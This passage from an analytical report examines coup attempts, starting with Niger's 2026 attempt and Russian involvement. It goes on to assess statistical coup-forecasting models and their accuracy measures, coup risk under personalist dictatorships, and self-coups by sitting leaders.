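| Russian intervention that day | Neither | Lowered ability | How decisive it was |

The intervention came after the attempt had begun, so although it was short-lived, it was not a trigger and can explain only the outcome. It also suggests that the rebels may have misjudged their odds. They seized the base where Africa Corps had its headquarters, which would have been a strange place to start if they expected the Russians to fight, unless they hoped to surprise them.

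Niger fits the structural argument fairly well. It had a successful coup within the previous five years and no open competition for leadership, so it would have scored as high-risk on at least two parts of the index. But it would have scored just as high in 2024, so the index cannot explain why the attempt came two years later. The deaths in Dosso are a plausible trigger, but Héni Nsaibia, an analyst at a conflict monitor, told ABC News that deadly attacks were "becoming commonplace". If so, many other attacks could also have triggered an attempt.

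The reports disagree about what the soldiers were trying to do. Niger's defence ministry called the attack a mutiny, and so did RFI's *Niger* (2026). According to allAfrica's *Niger Junta Remains in Control After Attempted Coup* (2026), Russia said it had helped repel an attempted coup, and the Alliance of Sahel States (Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso) condemned an attempted takeover. The junta had reason to play down a challenge to its rule, and Russia had reason to make its help sound important, so neither label is conclusive.

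The soldiers' choice of targets is better evidence of their aims. According to allAfrica's *West Africa* (2026), they moved on the palace and disrupted the state broadcaster. Those actions go well beyond a protest over supplies. If the soldiers meant to unseat Tchiani, the attack fits Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup attempt. But the Egmont Institute suggests they may have begun with a mutiny and widened their aims during the fighting. If so, the insurgency made them willing to disobey before it made them willing to seize power.

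Accounts of the Russian role differ mainly in emphasis. Alwihda Info's *Niger : le commandement militaire remercie le Corps africain russe* (2026) reports that the military command thanked Africa Corps for its help against a mutiny that the command described as quickly contained. An analyst quoted in allAfrica's *Niger Coup Attempt* (2026) thought the Russians had "saved the day". The long standoff at the base supports the analyst's view, although loyal soldiers also helped by stopping some of the rebels' reinforcements outside the city.

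### The danger to the other Sahel juntas

Ben Hammou sees similar pressures in Mali and Burkina Faso, where officers also seized power promising to defeat insurgents. In his account, juntas concentrate power without improving security, and the soldiers fighting the insurgents turn against them. The insurgencies that helped bring the juntas to power can therefore also threaten them. They are a long-term risk because they have lasted for years, but each new defeat can also trigger a coup attempt.

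Russian protection affects only the rebels' ability to carry out a coup. The analyst in allAfrica thought the attempt had left Tchiani's junta weaker and more dependent on Russia, and *Niger Mutiny Leaves Russia Stronger in the Sahel* (Ncube, 2026) also concludes that Moscow gained from it. A few hundred foreign troops in the capital can discourage plotters, but they do little to help a soldier in Dosso who lacks supplies. If Russia moved those troops elsewhere, the chance of a successful coup could rise within days, even if Niger's soldiers had no new grievance.

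## How well models forecast coup attempts

Forecasters can identify fairly well which governments are most at risk of a coup attempt, but even most of those governments get through any given year without one. Niger's structural risk, for example, was about as high in 2024 as in 2026, but soldiers attacked the palace only in 2026.

Unlike a researcher explaining a past coup, a forecaster can use only what people knew beforehand. This rule is easy to break by accident. *Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017* (2017), a Predictive Heuristics blog post by the forecaster Andreas Beger, gives an example. Ghana had a coup in 1966, which led to an election in 1969. A variable that counts the years until the next election would help a model "predict" the 1966 coup, although nobody could have known about that election before the coup.

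A model can also fit past data well by capturing chance patterns that will not recur. Researchers check for this with out-of-sample testing, in which they fit the model to one set of country-years and score its predictions for another. The most realistic version is to fit the model to earlier years and test it on later ones. Cross-validation often leaves out a random part of the data instead, and repeats this several times. This test is easier because the model may be fitted to a country's 1991 record and then tested on 1990.

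### Hits and false alarms

Most models give each country a probability of a coup attempt, and the forecaster flags the countries above some threshold. Recall is the share of attempts that occurred in flagged countries. Precision is the share of flagged countries that had an attempt.

Precision is usually low because attempts are rare. Suppose 5 of 160 countries have an attempt in a year. A model with 80% recall flags 4 of them. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 155 countries, it raises about 16 false alarms, so only about one flag in five is right. The table shows how the same model performs when attempts are rarer or more common.

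| Countries with an attempt, out of 160 | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 15.8 | 9% |
| 5 | 4.0 | 15.5 | 21% |
| 13 | 10.4 | 14.7 | 41% |

The last row roughly matches the Cline Center's wide definition, under which Baker and colleagues report coup activity in about 8% of countries in an average year. The first row is closer to the 2010s under Powell and Thyne's rules. A forecaster could therefore more than quadruple precision by changing the definition and the period, without forecasting any better.

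A stricter threshold raises precision but lowers recall. If there are five attempts, a threshold that catches 40% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other countries gives 2 hits and 3 false alarms. Two of the five flags are right, but the model misses three attempts. The better threshold depends on whether a missed attempt or a false alarm is worse for the user.

The overall share of correct predictions is a misleading score. A model that never predicts a coup would be correct for 97% of countries in the example, while the model that predicts four of the five attempts would be correct for only 90%. Murphy (2014), in *Predicting the coups of 2014*, reports the political scientist Jay Ulfelder's remark that predicting no coup is always the safest bet.

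Forecasters usually report the AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen country-year with a coup attempt above a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The model in the example would score at least about 0.85.

The AUC does not depend on how rare attempts are, so a model can score well and still raise mostly false alarms. The AUC-PR is the area under the curve of precision against recall, which is roughly the average precision across thresholds. A model that guesses at random has an AUC-PR about equal to the share of country-years with an attempt, which may be only 1 or 2%.

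### Early forecasts

Ulfelder published annual forecasts from 2012 to 2015, using statistical models whose predictors included a country's former coloniser, GDP and record of coups. His 2012 list put Niger first, Guinea-Bissau second and Mali tenth, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Coup predictions*. Soldiers seized power in Mali that March and in Guinea-Bissau that April, but Niger had no attempt that year.

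For 2014, Ulfelder expected nearly 80% of the countries with coup attempts to be in the top fifth of his ranking. *Calculating The Coup Odds* (The Dish, 2014) quotes his explanation that if four countries had attempts, three would probably be in that group. The top fifth of about 160 countries is 32, so about one in eleven countries in the group would have an attempt. The ranking is useful for deciding which countries to watch, but it is a poor basis for evacuating an embassy.

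Thailand's army seized power in May 2014. The country was tenth on Ulfelder's list and fourth on another team's list of 168 countries, according to Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014). The second team's forecast covered only April to September, but it included successful protest campaigns and rebellions as well as coups. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) describes the method, which combines several split-population duration models. These models separate countries that are at risk from those that are effectively immune and estimate how long the at-risk countries will go without an event, which resembles the distinction between structural risk and timing.

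Turkey had a coup attempt in July 2016, when in Ulfelder's data the country had a 2.5% chance of a coup. One attempt cannot show that this estimate was wrong, because if 40 countries each have a 2.5% chance, one of them should have an attempt in an average year. To test such probabilities, researchers have to compare many forecasts with what happened. International Crisis Group's *How Do You Forecast a Coup?* argues for using sources on the ground as well as statistics.

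In *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, Ward and Beger (2017) tested whether their own models would have done better on Turkey. With data only up to 2015, the models ranked Turkey 26th of 161 countries for any coup attempt in 2016 and 11th for a failed one. But Ward and Beger made this forecast after the attempt, when they could choose their models and predictors knowing what had happened.

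### Machine-learning forecasts

For 2017, Beger and Ward combined a lasso, a regression that drops weak predictors, with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Both methods can handle many predictors. The ones they used covered leaders, regime type, economic development, food and oil prices, and past coups.

Successful and failed coups were forecast separately, and the two forecasts were then combined to give the chance of at least one. For Turkey, the forecasts were 4% for a successful coup and 6% for a failed one. The chance of neither was 0.96 × 0.94, or about 90%, which left about a 10% chance of an attempt.

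Ward and Beger gave Burundi the highest chance of a coup attempt in 2017, at 12%. They also named Thailand, Turkey, the Central African Republic and Chad as countries at higher risk. None of the five had an attempt that year, but in November the army forced out President Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe, which was not among them. The result is disappointing, but it is a weak test of the forecast because even a country with a 12% chance should usually have no attempt.

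The total implied by the models was more clearly too high, at about five attempts worldwide compared with only two to four in recent years. Ward and Beger warned that an overestimate was likely because they had trained the models on decades when coups were more common. Such models can still rank countries well even if they overstate the risk in all of them.

The table gives scores for these forecasts, for a later version by the same forecasters (Predictive Heuristics, *How are coups measured?*), and for an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study, *Political Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024).

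| Forecast | Main predictors | Test years | AUC | AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and Beger, 2017 | Leaders, regime type, development, prices, past coups | 2007–2016 | 0.806 | 0.052 |
| Beger and Ward, 2020 | Leaders, elections, ethnic power, democracy, development | 2010–2019 | 0.810 | 0.047 |
| Cebotari and colleagues, 2024 | Population, growth, conflict, governance, past coups | 2020–2022 | 0.878 | Not reported |

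In the 2010–2019 test, 18 country-years had an attempt, or 1.2% of the total. An AUC-PR of 0.047 is about four times what guessing would achieve, but on average across thresholds, only about one in twenty flagged country-years had an attempt. The example with five attempts therefore made the models look better than they were for that decade.

Missing data may also make the 2017 scores unrepresentative. About 30% of all attempts since 1960 are missing from the dataset, many of them in newly independent countries where a coup was especially likely. Predictive Heuristics acknowledges this problem.

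CoupCast produced estimates every month instead of once a year. Curtis Bell developed it at One Earth Future, a nonprofit, using machine learning and a new dataset on leaders and elections. CoupCast published estimates until August 2021, just before the coups in Guinea in September and Sudan in October. One Earth Future's executive director told The Washington Post that he had come to doubt whether the forecasts could influence policy. The project moved to the University of Central Florida in December 2021. Jonathan Powell now directs it and planned to relaunch it in spring 2025.

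Cebotari and colleagues trained their model on data from 1970 to 2019 and tested it on 2020 to 2022. They believed they were the first to use machine learning to predict coups, although Beger and Ward had published random-forest forecasts seven years earlier. Of the ten countries that had coups or attempts from 2020 to early September 2023, all except Myanmar were among the 25 with the highest predicted risk.

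Sixteen of those 25 countries had no attempt. Cebotari and colleagues did not name them, citing the sensitivity of such predictions, so outsiders cannot check whether any came close to a coup. The 25 countries had 14 attempts over more than three and a half years, about one for every six or seven country-years. That is a good record, but less impressive than nine out of ten sounds.

The model's higher AUC does not show that it is better than Beger and Ward's. Fourteen of the 15 attempts from 2020 to 2023 took place in sub-Saharan Africa, so a model that gave high scores to poor countries with young populations and recent coups would have done well. Cebotari and colleagues say that their model captures lasting differences between countries better than temporary pressures. They did not try to predict immediate triggers, such as the reported dismissal of the head of Niger's presidential guard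 in July 2023.

Frequently updated news data might help models predict when a coup attempt will happen. *Predicting coups in real time*, a newer proposal for Africa, combines a random forest with World Bank data and GDELT, a database compiled automatically from news reports. News may help forecasters notice a crisis, but plotters work in secret, and most crises do not end in a coup.

Human forecasters also have trouble with timing. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d'état in Africa*, 69 people put the chance of one within six months at 28%, and Madagascar's army then seized power in 2025. Africa had seen nine successful coups since the start of 2020, and assuming the same rate would have given a chance of more than half. But there had been none since August 2023, so the group had some reason to think the run of coups had ended.

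### The LSE project

The student project at LSE used data on 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. Military influence in government was the strongest predictor, more than six times as important as the next one. A coup in the previous five years raised the predicted risk by about 10 percentage points. Growth, inflation and poverty were weak predictors on their own, although rising poverty was associated with higher risk in regimes between democracy and autocracy.

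By contrast, growth was among the more useful predictors for Cebotari and colleagues, and it was robust in the extreme bounds analysis. The results may differ partly because a predictor's importance depends on what else is in the model. Cebotari and colleagues did not include a direct measure of military influence in government, so the importance of related predictors, such as recent coups, could partly reflect that influence. They also removed some overlapping variables because importance is split among similar predictors.

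The ranking is also hard to reconcile with the LSE students' main conclusion that rapid changes predict coups better than long-run levels, because military influence in government usually changes slowly, except after a coup. Corruption predicted coups when the students looked at conditions over several years, but not when they looked at short-term changes. Stronger judicial constraints on the executive were associated with a higher risk of coups, which the students tentatively attribute to rulers using the courts as weapons. This association could also result from how the model divides credit among closely related political measures.

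Burkina Faso was the project's main success. One of the project's models compares each country with similar past cases, and nine of the ten closest matches for Burkina Faso later had coups. The country had two coups in 2022. It was a fairly easy case to forecast because it had a long record of coups, including the attempt in 2015, and neighbouring Mali had just had two. Cebotari and colleagues' model also rated it as high risk.

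The models missed the assault on the United States Capitol in January 2021 and the storming of government buildings in Brazil in January 2023. The students attribute this to the limits of structural data, not to a flaw in the models. Under Powell and Thyne's definition, neither event clearly counts as a coup attempt, since most of the people who stormed the buildings were civilians outside the state. In the American case, they also wanted to keep the sitting president in office. A model of military coups can reasonably exclude such events, but if the data count them as attempts, missing them should lower its recall.

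The project's claim about Haiti also depends on how a coup is defined. The students report that Haiti had a coup in 2024, weeks after its risk rose sharply. They don't describe the event, but it was presumably the fall of Prime Minister Ariel Henry. Armed gangs attacked prisons, police stations and the airport in Port-au-Prince while he was abroad, and in March he announced that he would resign. The gangs were outside the state, so this was not a coup under Powell and Thyne's definition. The claim is defensible only under the wider definition used by the Cline Center, which was the source of the project's data.

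Haiti is also weak evidence that the method works. The students call Haiti's predicted probability of about 0.3 relatively low. But only about 8% of countries have coup activity in an average year, so a true 30% chance would be nearly four times the average risk. If 0.3 was low for this model, the model's probabilities were much higher than the actual frequency of coups.

The students instead emphasise Haiti's z-score of 1.57, meaning its risk was 1.57 standard deviations above its own average. If each country's risk followed a bell curve, its score would be that high in about 6% of years, so about nine of 150 countries would reach that score each year. To judge the warning, we would need to know how many other countries had similar scores but no coup.

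### Whether disposition or ability adds more accuracy

One way to measure what a predictor contributes is to remove it from a model and see how much the score falls. Bove and Rivera (2015) did this in *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies*, using data on 114 autocracies from 1950 to 2004. They made two arguments, both mainly about disposition. They expected elected legislatures to reduce coups by letting powerful people bargain with the ruler, and purges to increase coups because frightened members of the elite might strike first.

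| Model | AUC on the data used to fit it | Cross-validated AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All predictors | 0.849 | 0.87 |
| Without spending per soldier | 0.845 | Not reported |
| Without protest | 0.832 | Close to the full model |
| Without legislatures | 0.777 | 0.80 |
| Without legislatures or purges | 0.754 | 0.76 |

Removing legislatures from the model lowered the AUC by 0.072, and removing purges as well lowered it by another 0.023. Removing spending per soldier lowered it by only 0.004, although the variable was statistically significant. A predictor can have a real effect but add little to a forecast if it varies too little or overlaps with other predictors.

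These results do not establish that disposition is more useful than ability for forecasting, because the test did not compare good measures of the two. Legislatures may affect ability as well as disposition. Bove and Rivera argue that they help a ruler identify dissatisfied members of the elite, whom he can then punish before they act. Spending per soldier also affects both, and the model did not include a presidential guard or other rival force.

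The timing of the data is a more serious problem. Successful plotters often close the legislature, so a country may be recorded as having no legislature in the year of a coup partly because of the coup itself. Bove and Rivera found that legislatures still predicted fewer coups when they used data from one, two or three years earlier. Purges from one year earlier were not a significant predictor, but those from two and three years earlier were. However, the accuracy test used the main model, which apparently relied on same-year data, so it may overstate how much either variable would help a forecaster.

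The study also left out failed attempts, so its results can't distinguish an effect on attempts from an effect on success. The full model scored higher in cross-validation than on the data used to fit it, which is unusual, so small differences between the scores deserve little weight.

The students in the LSE project say that the strongest predictors reflect both disposition and ability. The project seems to favour ability because they classify military influence in government as a sign that officers have the means to take power, but such influence also affects disposition.

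Beger and Ward left out data on military spending and rival forces because too many values were missing, but their forecasts still reached an AUC of about 0.8. They did include mobile phone and internet use, partly because these may reduce plotters' ability to control the news and convince people that they have already won. However, both spread as coups were becoming rarer worldwide, so they may improve a model's forecasts only because they indicate the decade.

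Separate forecasts of successful and failed coups are also inconclusive. In the 2007–2016 test, the AUC was 0.732 for successful coups and 0.836 for failed ones. In the 2010–2019 test, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.781 and 0.800, but there were only 10 successful and 9 failed cases. Beger considered forecasting attempts first and then their outcomes, as selection models do, but decided that about 300 attempts were too few for a reliable test on cases outside the training data.

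A fairer comparison would test two versions of a model on the same later years, one without any of the disposition variables and one without any of the ability variables. Researchers would first need better data on ability. Predictive Heuristics notes that some of the most relevant facts about an army, such as infighting, are hard to measure.

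## Coup risk in personalist dictatorships

In a personalist dictatorship, one leader controls appointments, policy and the security forces, and no party or junta can restrain him. His control makes a coup harder to carry out, but it also gives the people he shuts out a reason to want one. Researchers can often find out who appoints an army's commanders, though they can rarely observe infighting within it.

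### How researchers measure personal rule

The political scientist Barbara Geddes made personalist regimes a separate category in 1999, alongside military and party-based ones. With Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, she later assigned each dictatorship to one category for its whole duration. As Escribà-Folch and Timoneda recount in *Personalism in Dictatorships*, the political scientist Milan Svolik objected that these categories measure different aspects of a regime. This makes it hard to say when a military dictatorship becomes a personalist one.

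In 2018 Geddes, Wright and Frantz introduced a score that can change every year. It combines eight indicators of what the ruler has done.

| Security forces | Party and government |
|---|---|
| Controls the security services personally | Gives high office to people loyal to him |
| Promotes officers for loyalty or from his own group | Has created a new party to support him |
| Has created a guard or paramilitary force loyal to him | Chooses the party's executive committee |
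| Jails or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial | Has no such committee, or one that merely approves his decisions |

A statistical model turns these indicators into a score between 0 and 1. Several of them are also methods of coup-proofing, so a link between high scores and few coups cannot show which method worked.

Personalism scores rise quickly in a ruler's first years and level off after about twenty. But half of all dictators lose office within about five years, so the later averages come from an unusual group of survivors. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) also argue that researchers should study personal rule as a gradual process, because fixed labels hide important changes.

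### Strongmen and juntas

An officer can lead either a junta or a personalist dictatorship. *Military Rule* (Geddes, Frantz and Wright, 2014) distinguishes the two by whether other officers can limit what he does. Members of a junta often insist that the general who becomes dictator retire from active duty, so that he has less control over their careers. They also tend to keep the security services in the normal chain of command. Augusto Pinochet of Chile, by contrast, stayed on active duty and controlled army promotions and retirements for 16 years.

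Juntas lose their leaders more often than other dictatorships do, usually to fellow officers. Those officers still command troops and can remove one general without giving up military rule. Military strongmen are more likely than juntas or civilian dictators to fall to an insurgency, a popular uprising or a foreign invasion.

### Replacing the leader or ending the regime

Chin, Carter and Wright's Colpus dataset separates reshuffling coups, which replace only the leader, from regime-change coups, which also remove the ruling group. The data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* lists successful reshuffling coups, including four in Bolivia and two each in Argentina, Honduras, Ghana and Guatemala.

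When a coup fails, coders have to judge what the plotters would have done with power. In 1970 Colonel Octave Cayard of Haiti's coast guard shelled President François Duvalier's palace from three ships. Because Duvalier had sidelined the regular armed forces, the coders assumed Cayard would have shut out Duvalier's family, and they recorded an attempted regime change. In 1989 four officers kidnapped Haiti's ruler, General Prosper Avril, but his guards rescued him. The coders recorded a failed reshuffling.

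The coding rules make reshuffling attempts look rarer under personalist rulers. Coders treat an attempt to stop a ruler from concentrating power as an attempted regime change, because they assume the plotters would have governed without his family or main ethnic supporters. For successful coups, they use Geddes, Wright and Frantz's dates for the end of each regime, and removing a ruler usually ends a regime that consists largely of him and his relatives.

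### How often personalist rulers face coups

Zhu puts the rate of coup attempts in personalist dictatorships at about 8 per 100 country-years and their success rate at 44%, which implies about 3.5 successful coups per 100 country-years. That is at least twice the rate under dominant parties, so personalist rulers are not especially safe from coups in general.

Aksoy, Carter and Wright (2015), in *Terrorism In Dictatorships*, make the narrower claim that personalist rulers are "relatively immune" to successful reshuffling coups. They argue that these rulers have already removed the insiders who could have held them to account. The table gives their models' estimates for countries without terrorist attacks in the previous year. A positive number means a higher risk than in other dictatorships, and standard errors are in brackets.

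| Regime | Reshuffling coup | Regime-change coup |
|---|---|---|
| Personalist | −0.02 (0.54) | 0.34 (0.39) |
| Military | 2.83 (0.48) | −0.06 (0.60) |

Military regimes clearly have more reshuffling coups than other dictatorships, but the estimate for personalist regimes is close to zero and very imprecise. The case that personalist regimes are immune to these coups rests mainly on what happens after terrorist attacks. Attacks made reshuffling coups more likely in other dictatorships, apparently because insiders replaced leaders who could not keep order. In personalist regimes the estimated effect was negative, but the standard error was so large that the true effect could be zero. Estimates this extreme usually mean that the data contain almost no relevant cases. These results therefore do not establish that personalist regimes have fewer reshuffling coups than party-based ones.

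According to PoliSciData's summary of *Reshaping the Threat Environment* (Chin, Escribà-Folch and colleagues, 2022), the main threat from elites is reshuffling coups when a regime's yearly personalism score is low and regime-change coups when it is middling. When the score is high, rivals increasingly turn to assassination. An assassin needs fewer allies than a coup plotter, so this pattern suggests that some rivals still want to remove the ruler but can no longer organise a coup.

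### Exclusion and control

A ruler who takes power from his allies may provoke the coup he fears. *The Rush To Personalize*, by Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, describes how this happened in Algeria. Houari Boumédiène seized power in 1965 and ruled with a council of 26 members, 22 of them officers. By 1967 a faction led by the army's commander, Colonel Tahar Zbiri, increasingly controlled the council. Boumédiène stopped convening it and then, on 10 December, dismissed or reassigned five members. Four days later Zbiri launched a coup, but he had overestimated his support, and loyal gendarmes and air force units turned back his tanks.

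The dismissals made Zbiri's faction more willing to act, and the coup's failure then let Boumédiène weaken the faction. He abolished the general staff, took personal command of the armed forces and put his own men in key defence posts. By 1970 the council had only 14 members. These changes left Zbiri's supporters with much less power to remove Boumédiène, even though they had more reason to resent him than before.

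*Dictators, personalized security forces, and coups* (Song 2022) finds that personal control of the security forces lowers coup risk, and offers two reasons. Commanders who owe their posts to the ruler expect to fall with him, so they are less disposed to attempt a coup. The ruler also knows more about what they are doing, which makes a plot harder to carry out. The overall drop in coup risk cannot show how much each reason contributes.

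Escribà-Folch, Böhmelt and Pilster (2020) found that personalist dictators also use counterbalancing more than other autocrats do. Some recruit foreigners, and *The dictator's legionnaires* (Mehrl and Escribà-Folch, 2023) argues that this makes the army less able to stage a coup. But any force strong enough to protect a ruler can also turn on him, as General Tchiani's presidential guard did in Niger in 2023.

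Personal rule does not always raise disposition. *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* finds that dictators who create their own party face fewer coups and coup attempts. Creating a party raises the ruler's personalism score, but the party can also give more people a stake in his survival. Purges reduce that stake for the people they threaten. Bove and Rivera linked purges to more coups and argue that purges shrink the ruler's base of support.

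### How a ruler becomes too strong to remove

Svolik's model explains how a ruler can escape the threat of a coup. The ruler tries to take power from his allies, who can respond by overthrowing him. But they see only imperfect signs of what he is doing, and a coup is risky, so they sometimes don't respond to a real power grab. Each power grab he gets away with makes a later coup less likely to succeed. Eventually his allies can no longer credibly threaten him, and he becomes what Svolik calls an established autocrat.

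Suppose that 100 rulers each attempt a power grab every year, and that their allies notice 40% of the attempts. The allies respond with a coup if its chance of success is above 0.45. That chance starts at 0.7 and falls by 0.1 after each year the ruler survives. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Year | Chance a coup succeeds | Rulers in office | Coup attempts | Rulers overthrown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
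| 1 | 0.7 | 100 | 40 | 28 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 72 | 29 | 17 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 55 | 22 | 11 |
| 4 and later | 0.4 or lower | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Coup attempts stop in the fourth year because the chance of success has fallen below 0.45, the lowest the allies will accept. That threshold has not changed, so they are as willing as before. If the power grabs had also made them angry enough to accept a 0.35 chance, they would have kept trying for another year. To become established, a ruler therefore has to reduce his allies' ability to carry out a coup faster than he raises their disposition to attempt one.

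Real coup risk could also fall over a ruler's time in office without this process. If some rulers are strong from the start, the weak ones will lose power early and only the strong ones will remain. Timoneda and colleagues object separately that a ruler can hardly create a new guard or replace senior commanders in secret, and so must act when the elite cannot easily respond.

### When rulers dare to purge

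Sudduth argues that rulers purge when a coup against them is temporarily unlikely to succeed. One such time is the first few years after a ruler seizes power in a coup, because he leads a loyal group that has just replaced the old elite. This would help explain why studies disagree about purges. If rulers purge when it is safe, the resentment that purges cause may not lead to more coup attempts.

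Other conditions can give a ruler an advantage. A foreign ally may send troops to defend him, and Timoneda and colleagues cite research showing that defence alliances make purges more likely. Geddes, Wright and Frantz argue that a ruler can bargain separately with each faction of a divided elite, so he can win their support with fewer concessions. Kaire (2022) similarly argues in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain* that elites who lack cohesion may be unable to restrain a dictator even when he shares power widely.

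However, not every dismissal is a purge. *Reshuffles or Dismissals* (Baturo and Olar, 2026) points out that dictators routinely appoint, demote and move people for ordinary reasons. A study that counts every dismissal as a purge may find that purges have little effect on coups, because many of the people it counts as purged had no serious grievance.

### Failed coups as openings for personal rule

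Timoneda and colleagues argue that a failed coup gives a ruler a motive and an opportunity to take more power. It shows him that he is in danger and exposes many of his enemies. Insiders who stayed out of the plot may accept his new powers because they fear losing their own positions if another faction takes over.

Data on dictatorships in 114 countries from 1946 to 2010 include 139 failed coups. A ruler's personalism score was about 0.07 higher in the three years after a failed coup than in the three years before it. In a typical year without a coup attempt, a ruler's score rose by only 0.009.

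The increase was concentrated in control over the security forces, which rose by 0.09 to 0.13, depending on the coup data. Control over the party rose less, and that rise was not statistically significant. The result for the security forces held when Timoneda and colleagues left out purges, so it does not simply reflect the arrest of the plotters.

A year after a failed coup, the scores of 23 rulers who survived one were 0.06 higher than those of a weighted combination of similar rulers who had not faced a failed coup. The two groups' scores had followed similar paths before then. The comparison group came from 39 rulers whom coups eventually overthrew. If those rulers were unusually weak, they may have been unable to take more power in any case, which would exaggerate the effect.

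Failed assassinations and new civil wars did not produce a similar jump. This supports the argument that a failed coup matters because it reveals who inside the regime is loyal. But the effect is less certain over a ruler's whole time in office. Estimates that compare the same ruler at different times fall to about 0.05 and are no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

The changes in some countries were much larger than average.

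| Country | Failed coup | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1971 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Algeria | 1967 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Iraq | 1973 | 0.52 | 0.78 |

In Sierra Leone, President Siaka Stevens had already begun removing officers from the Temne ethnic group when a Temne brigadier, John Bangura, joined an attempt to overthrow him in March 1971. After the attempt failed, Stevens brought in 200 to 300 soldiers from Guinea and paid his remaining troops to accept disarmament. He also purged more Temne officers and created a new paramilitary force. The purges gave many soldiers a new grievance, but the other measures left them little ability to act on it.

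### Contentment or incapacity

When an established strongman faces few coup attempts, it is most likely because his opponents are unable to act. Song found that personalised security forces stop protecting against coups once the dictator leaves office. If officers had come to accept the regime itself, some of that protection should have outlasted him. But they may have been content under him if he rewarded them personally.

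Insurgencies and uprisings often bring strongmen down, which suggests widespread opposition and is further evidence that would-be plotters lack the ability to stage a coup. Powell argues that heavily coup-proofed autocracies see more civil war when coup risk is high because their rulers hesitate to send their best units away to fight. A lack of protest is also poor evidence of consent. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* argues that some dictators use personally loyal security forces to deter uprisings as well as coups.

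Inability is a weaker explanation when members of the ruler's inner circle do not attempt a coup. A relative who commands the presidential guard may be able to attempt one, but he would probably lose his position under another ruler, so he may prefer the status quo even if he dislikes the current ruler.

Muammar Gaddafi's rule in Libya shows that opposition can persist as a ruler tightens his control. In 1975, members of his ruling council attempted a coup. He cut the council from twelve members to five, later abolished it, and filled sensitive army posts with men from his tribe. An air force unit rebelled in 1980, and he needed East German advisers to defeat it. He then built several paramilitary forces, but members of the Warfalla, a tribe that had been allied with him, took part in another failed coup in 1993. He stayed in power until 2011, when his opponents overthrew and killed him in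 a civil war.

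## Leaders who seize more power from office

When Muammar Gaddafi cut his ruling council from twelve members to five, he took power from his colleagues and kept his own post. Standard coup data leave out moves like this because the chief executive is the perpetrator, not the target.

A leader already in office can seize more power in two ways. A self-coup is illegal and usually sudden, as when a president sends troops to close parliament. In executive aggrandizement, an elected leader weakens the checks on the office one at a time, largely through formally legal steps such as adding friendly judges to a court. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo brought the term "executive aggrandizement" into wide use in 2016. She argued that ordinary coups and self-coups had both become rarer since the Cold War, while gradual methods had become more common.

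Researchers disagree about what counts as a self-coup. In OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025), the political scientist Aurel Croissant says its essential feature is leaders or their supporters stopping another branch of government from doing its constitutional duties. In *What is a self-coup?*, Chin and Wright describe illegal acts against courts, parliament or others in the regime by a leader who wants more power or more time in office. Their examples include Donald Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election, an event that models of military coups are not built to predict.

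Zhu's *Leadership Transitions and Survival* defines an "autocoup" more narrowly, as a leader's refusal to hand over power when the law requires it. This parallels an ordinary coup, except that it blocks the next leader instead of removing the current one. Under this definition, a president who shuts parliament halfway through a term but still means to leave on time has not staged an autocoup.

### How often self-coups succeed

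The table compares two datasets on self-coups with Powell and Thyne's data on ordinary coups, as Zhu reports them.

| Events counted | Years | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders overstaying their terms (Zhu) | 1945–2024 | 110 | 87 (79%) |
| Sudden, illegal power grabs by leaders (Goldsmith) | 1950–2022 | 147 | Not reported |
| Ordinary coups | 1950–2024 | 491 | 245 (50%) |

*Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) combined eight existing datasets with new research and found 237 possible self-coups. Of these, 147 met its criteria, and the other 90, more than a third, were doubtful because they did not fully meet them. Goldsmith found that scholars disagreed even on where and when self-coups had happened. Wikipedia's *Coup d'état* gives a similar estimate of 148 attempts from 1946 to early 2021, with 110 in autocracies and 38 in democracies.

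Some of the gap between 79% and 50% could come from failures missing from Zhu's data. A colonel's coup attempt becomes public when the tanks move, whereas a president may suggest a third term, meet resistance and drop the idea before anyone calls it an attempt. But the success rate would fall to 50% only if 64 failures were missing, nearly three times the 23 in the data. Leaders who try to overstay therefore probably succeed more often than coup plotters.

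The 79% success rate does not mean that a typical president could overstay. Zhu also finds that leaders who overstay remain in power longer than leaders who enter through coups, and argues that those who try to overstay and fail usually suffer milder consequences. Given these incentives, we would expect far more leaders to try if everyone had a 79% chance of success. Either most leaders do not want to overstay, or those who try have unusually good chances.

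### What makes a leader willing and able

Unlike an officer who stages a coup, a leader already holds the post he wants, so his disposition depends mainly on what he expects to lose. A term limit sets a date for that loss, and a leader who expects to lose the next election is in much the same position. Leaving office is worse for a leader who fears prosecution. Some leaders also act well before their terms end because a hostile parliament prevents them from governing.

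The values below are invented for illustration, and the thresholds come from the same calculation as for officers.

| Leader's situation | Winning | Status quo | Failing | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can stay in office lawfully | 10 | 9 | −5 | 0.93 |
| Must leave, but can retire safely | 10 | 4 | −5 | 0.6 |
| Must leave and expects prosecution | 10 | −2 | −5 | 0.2 |
| The same, but failure means life in prison | 10 | −2 | −20 | 0.6 |

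Prosecution can therefore deter a self-coup or encourage one. Severe punishment for a failed self-coup makes leaders more cautious, but the threat of prison for earlier crimes, such as corruption, gives them a reason to hold on to office.

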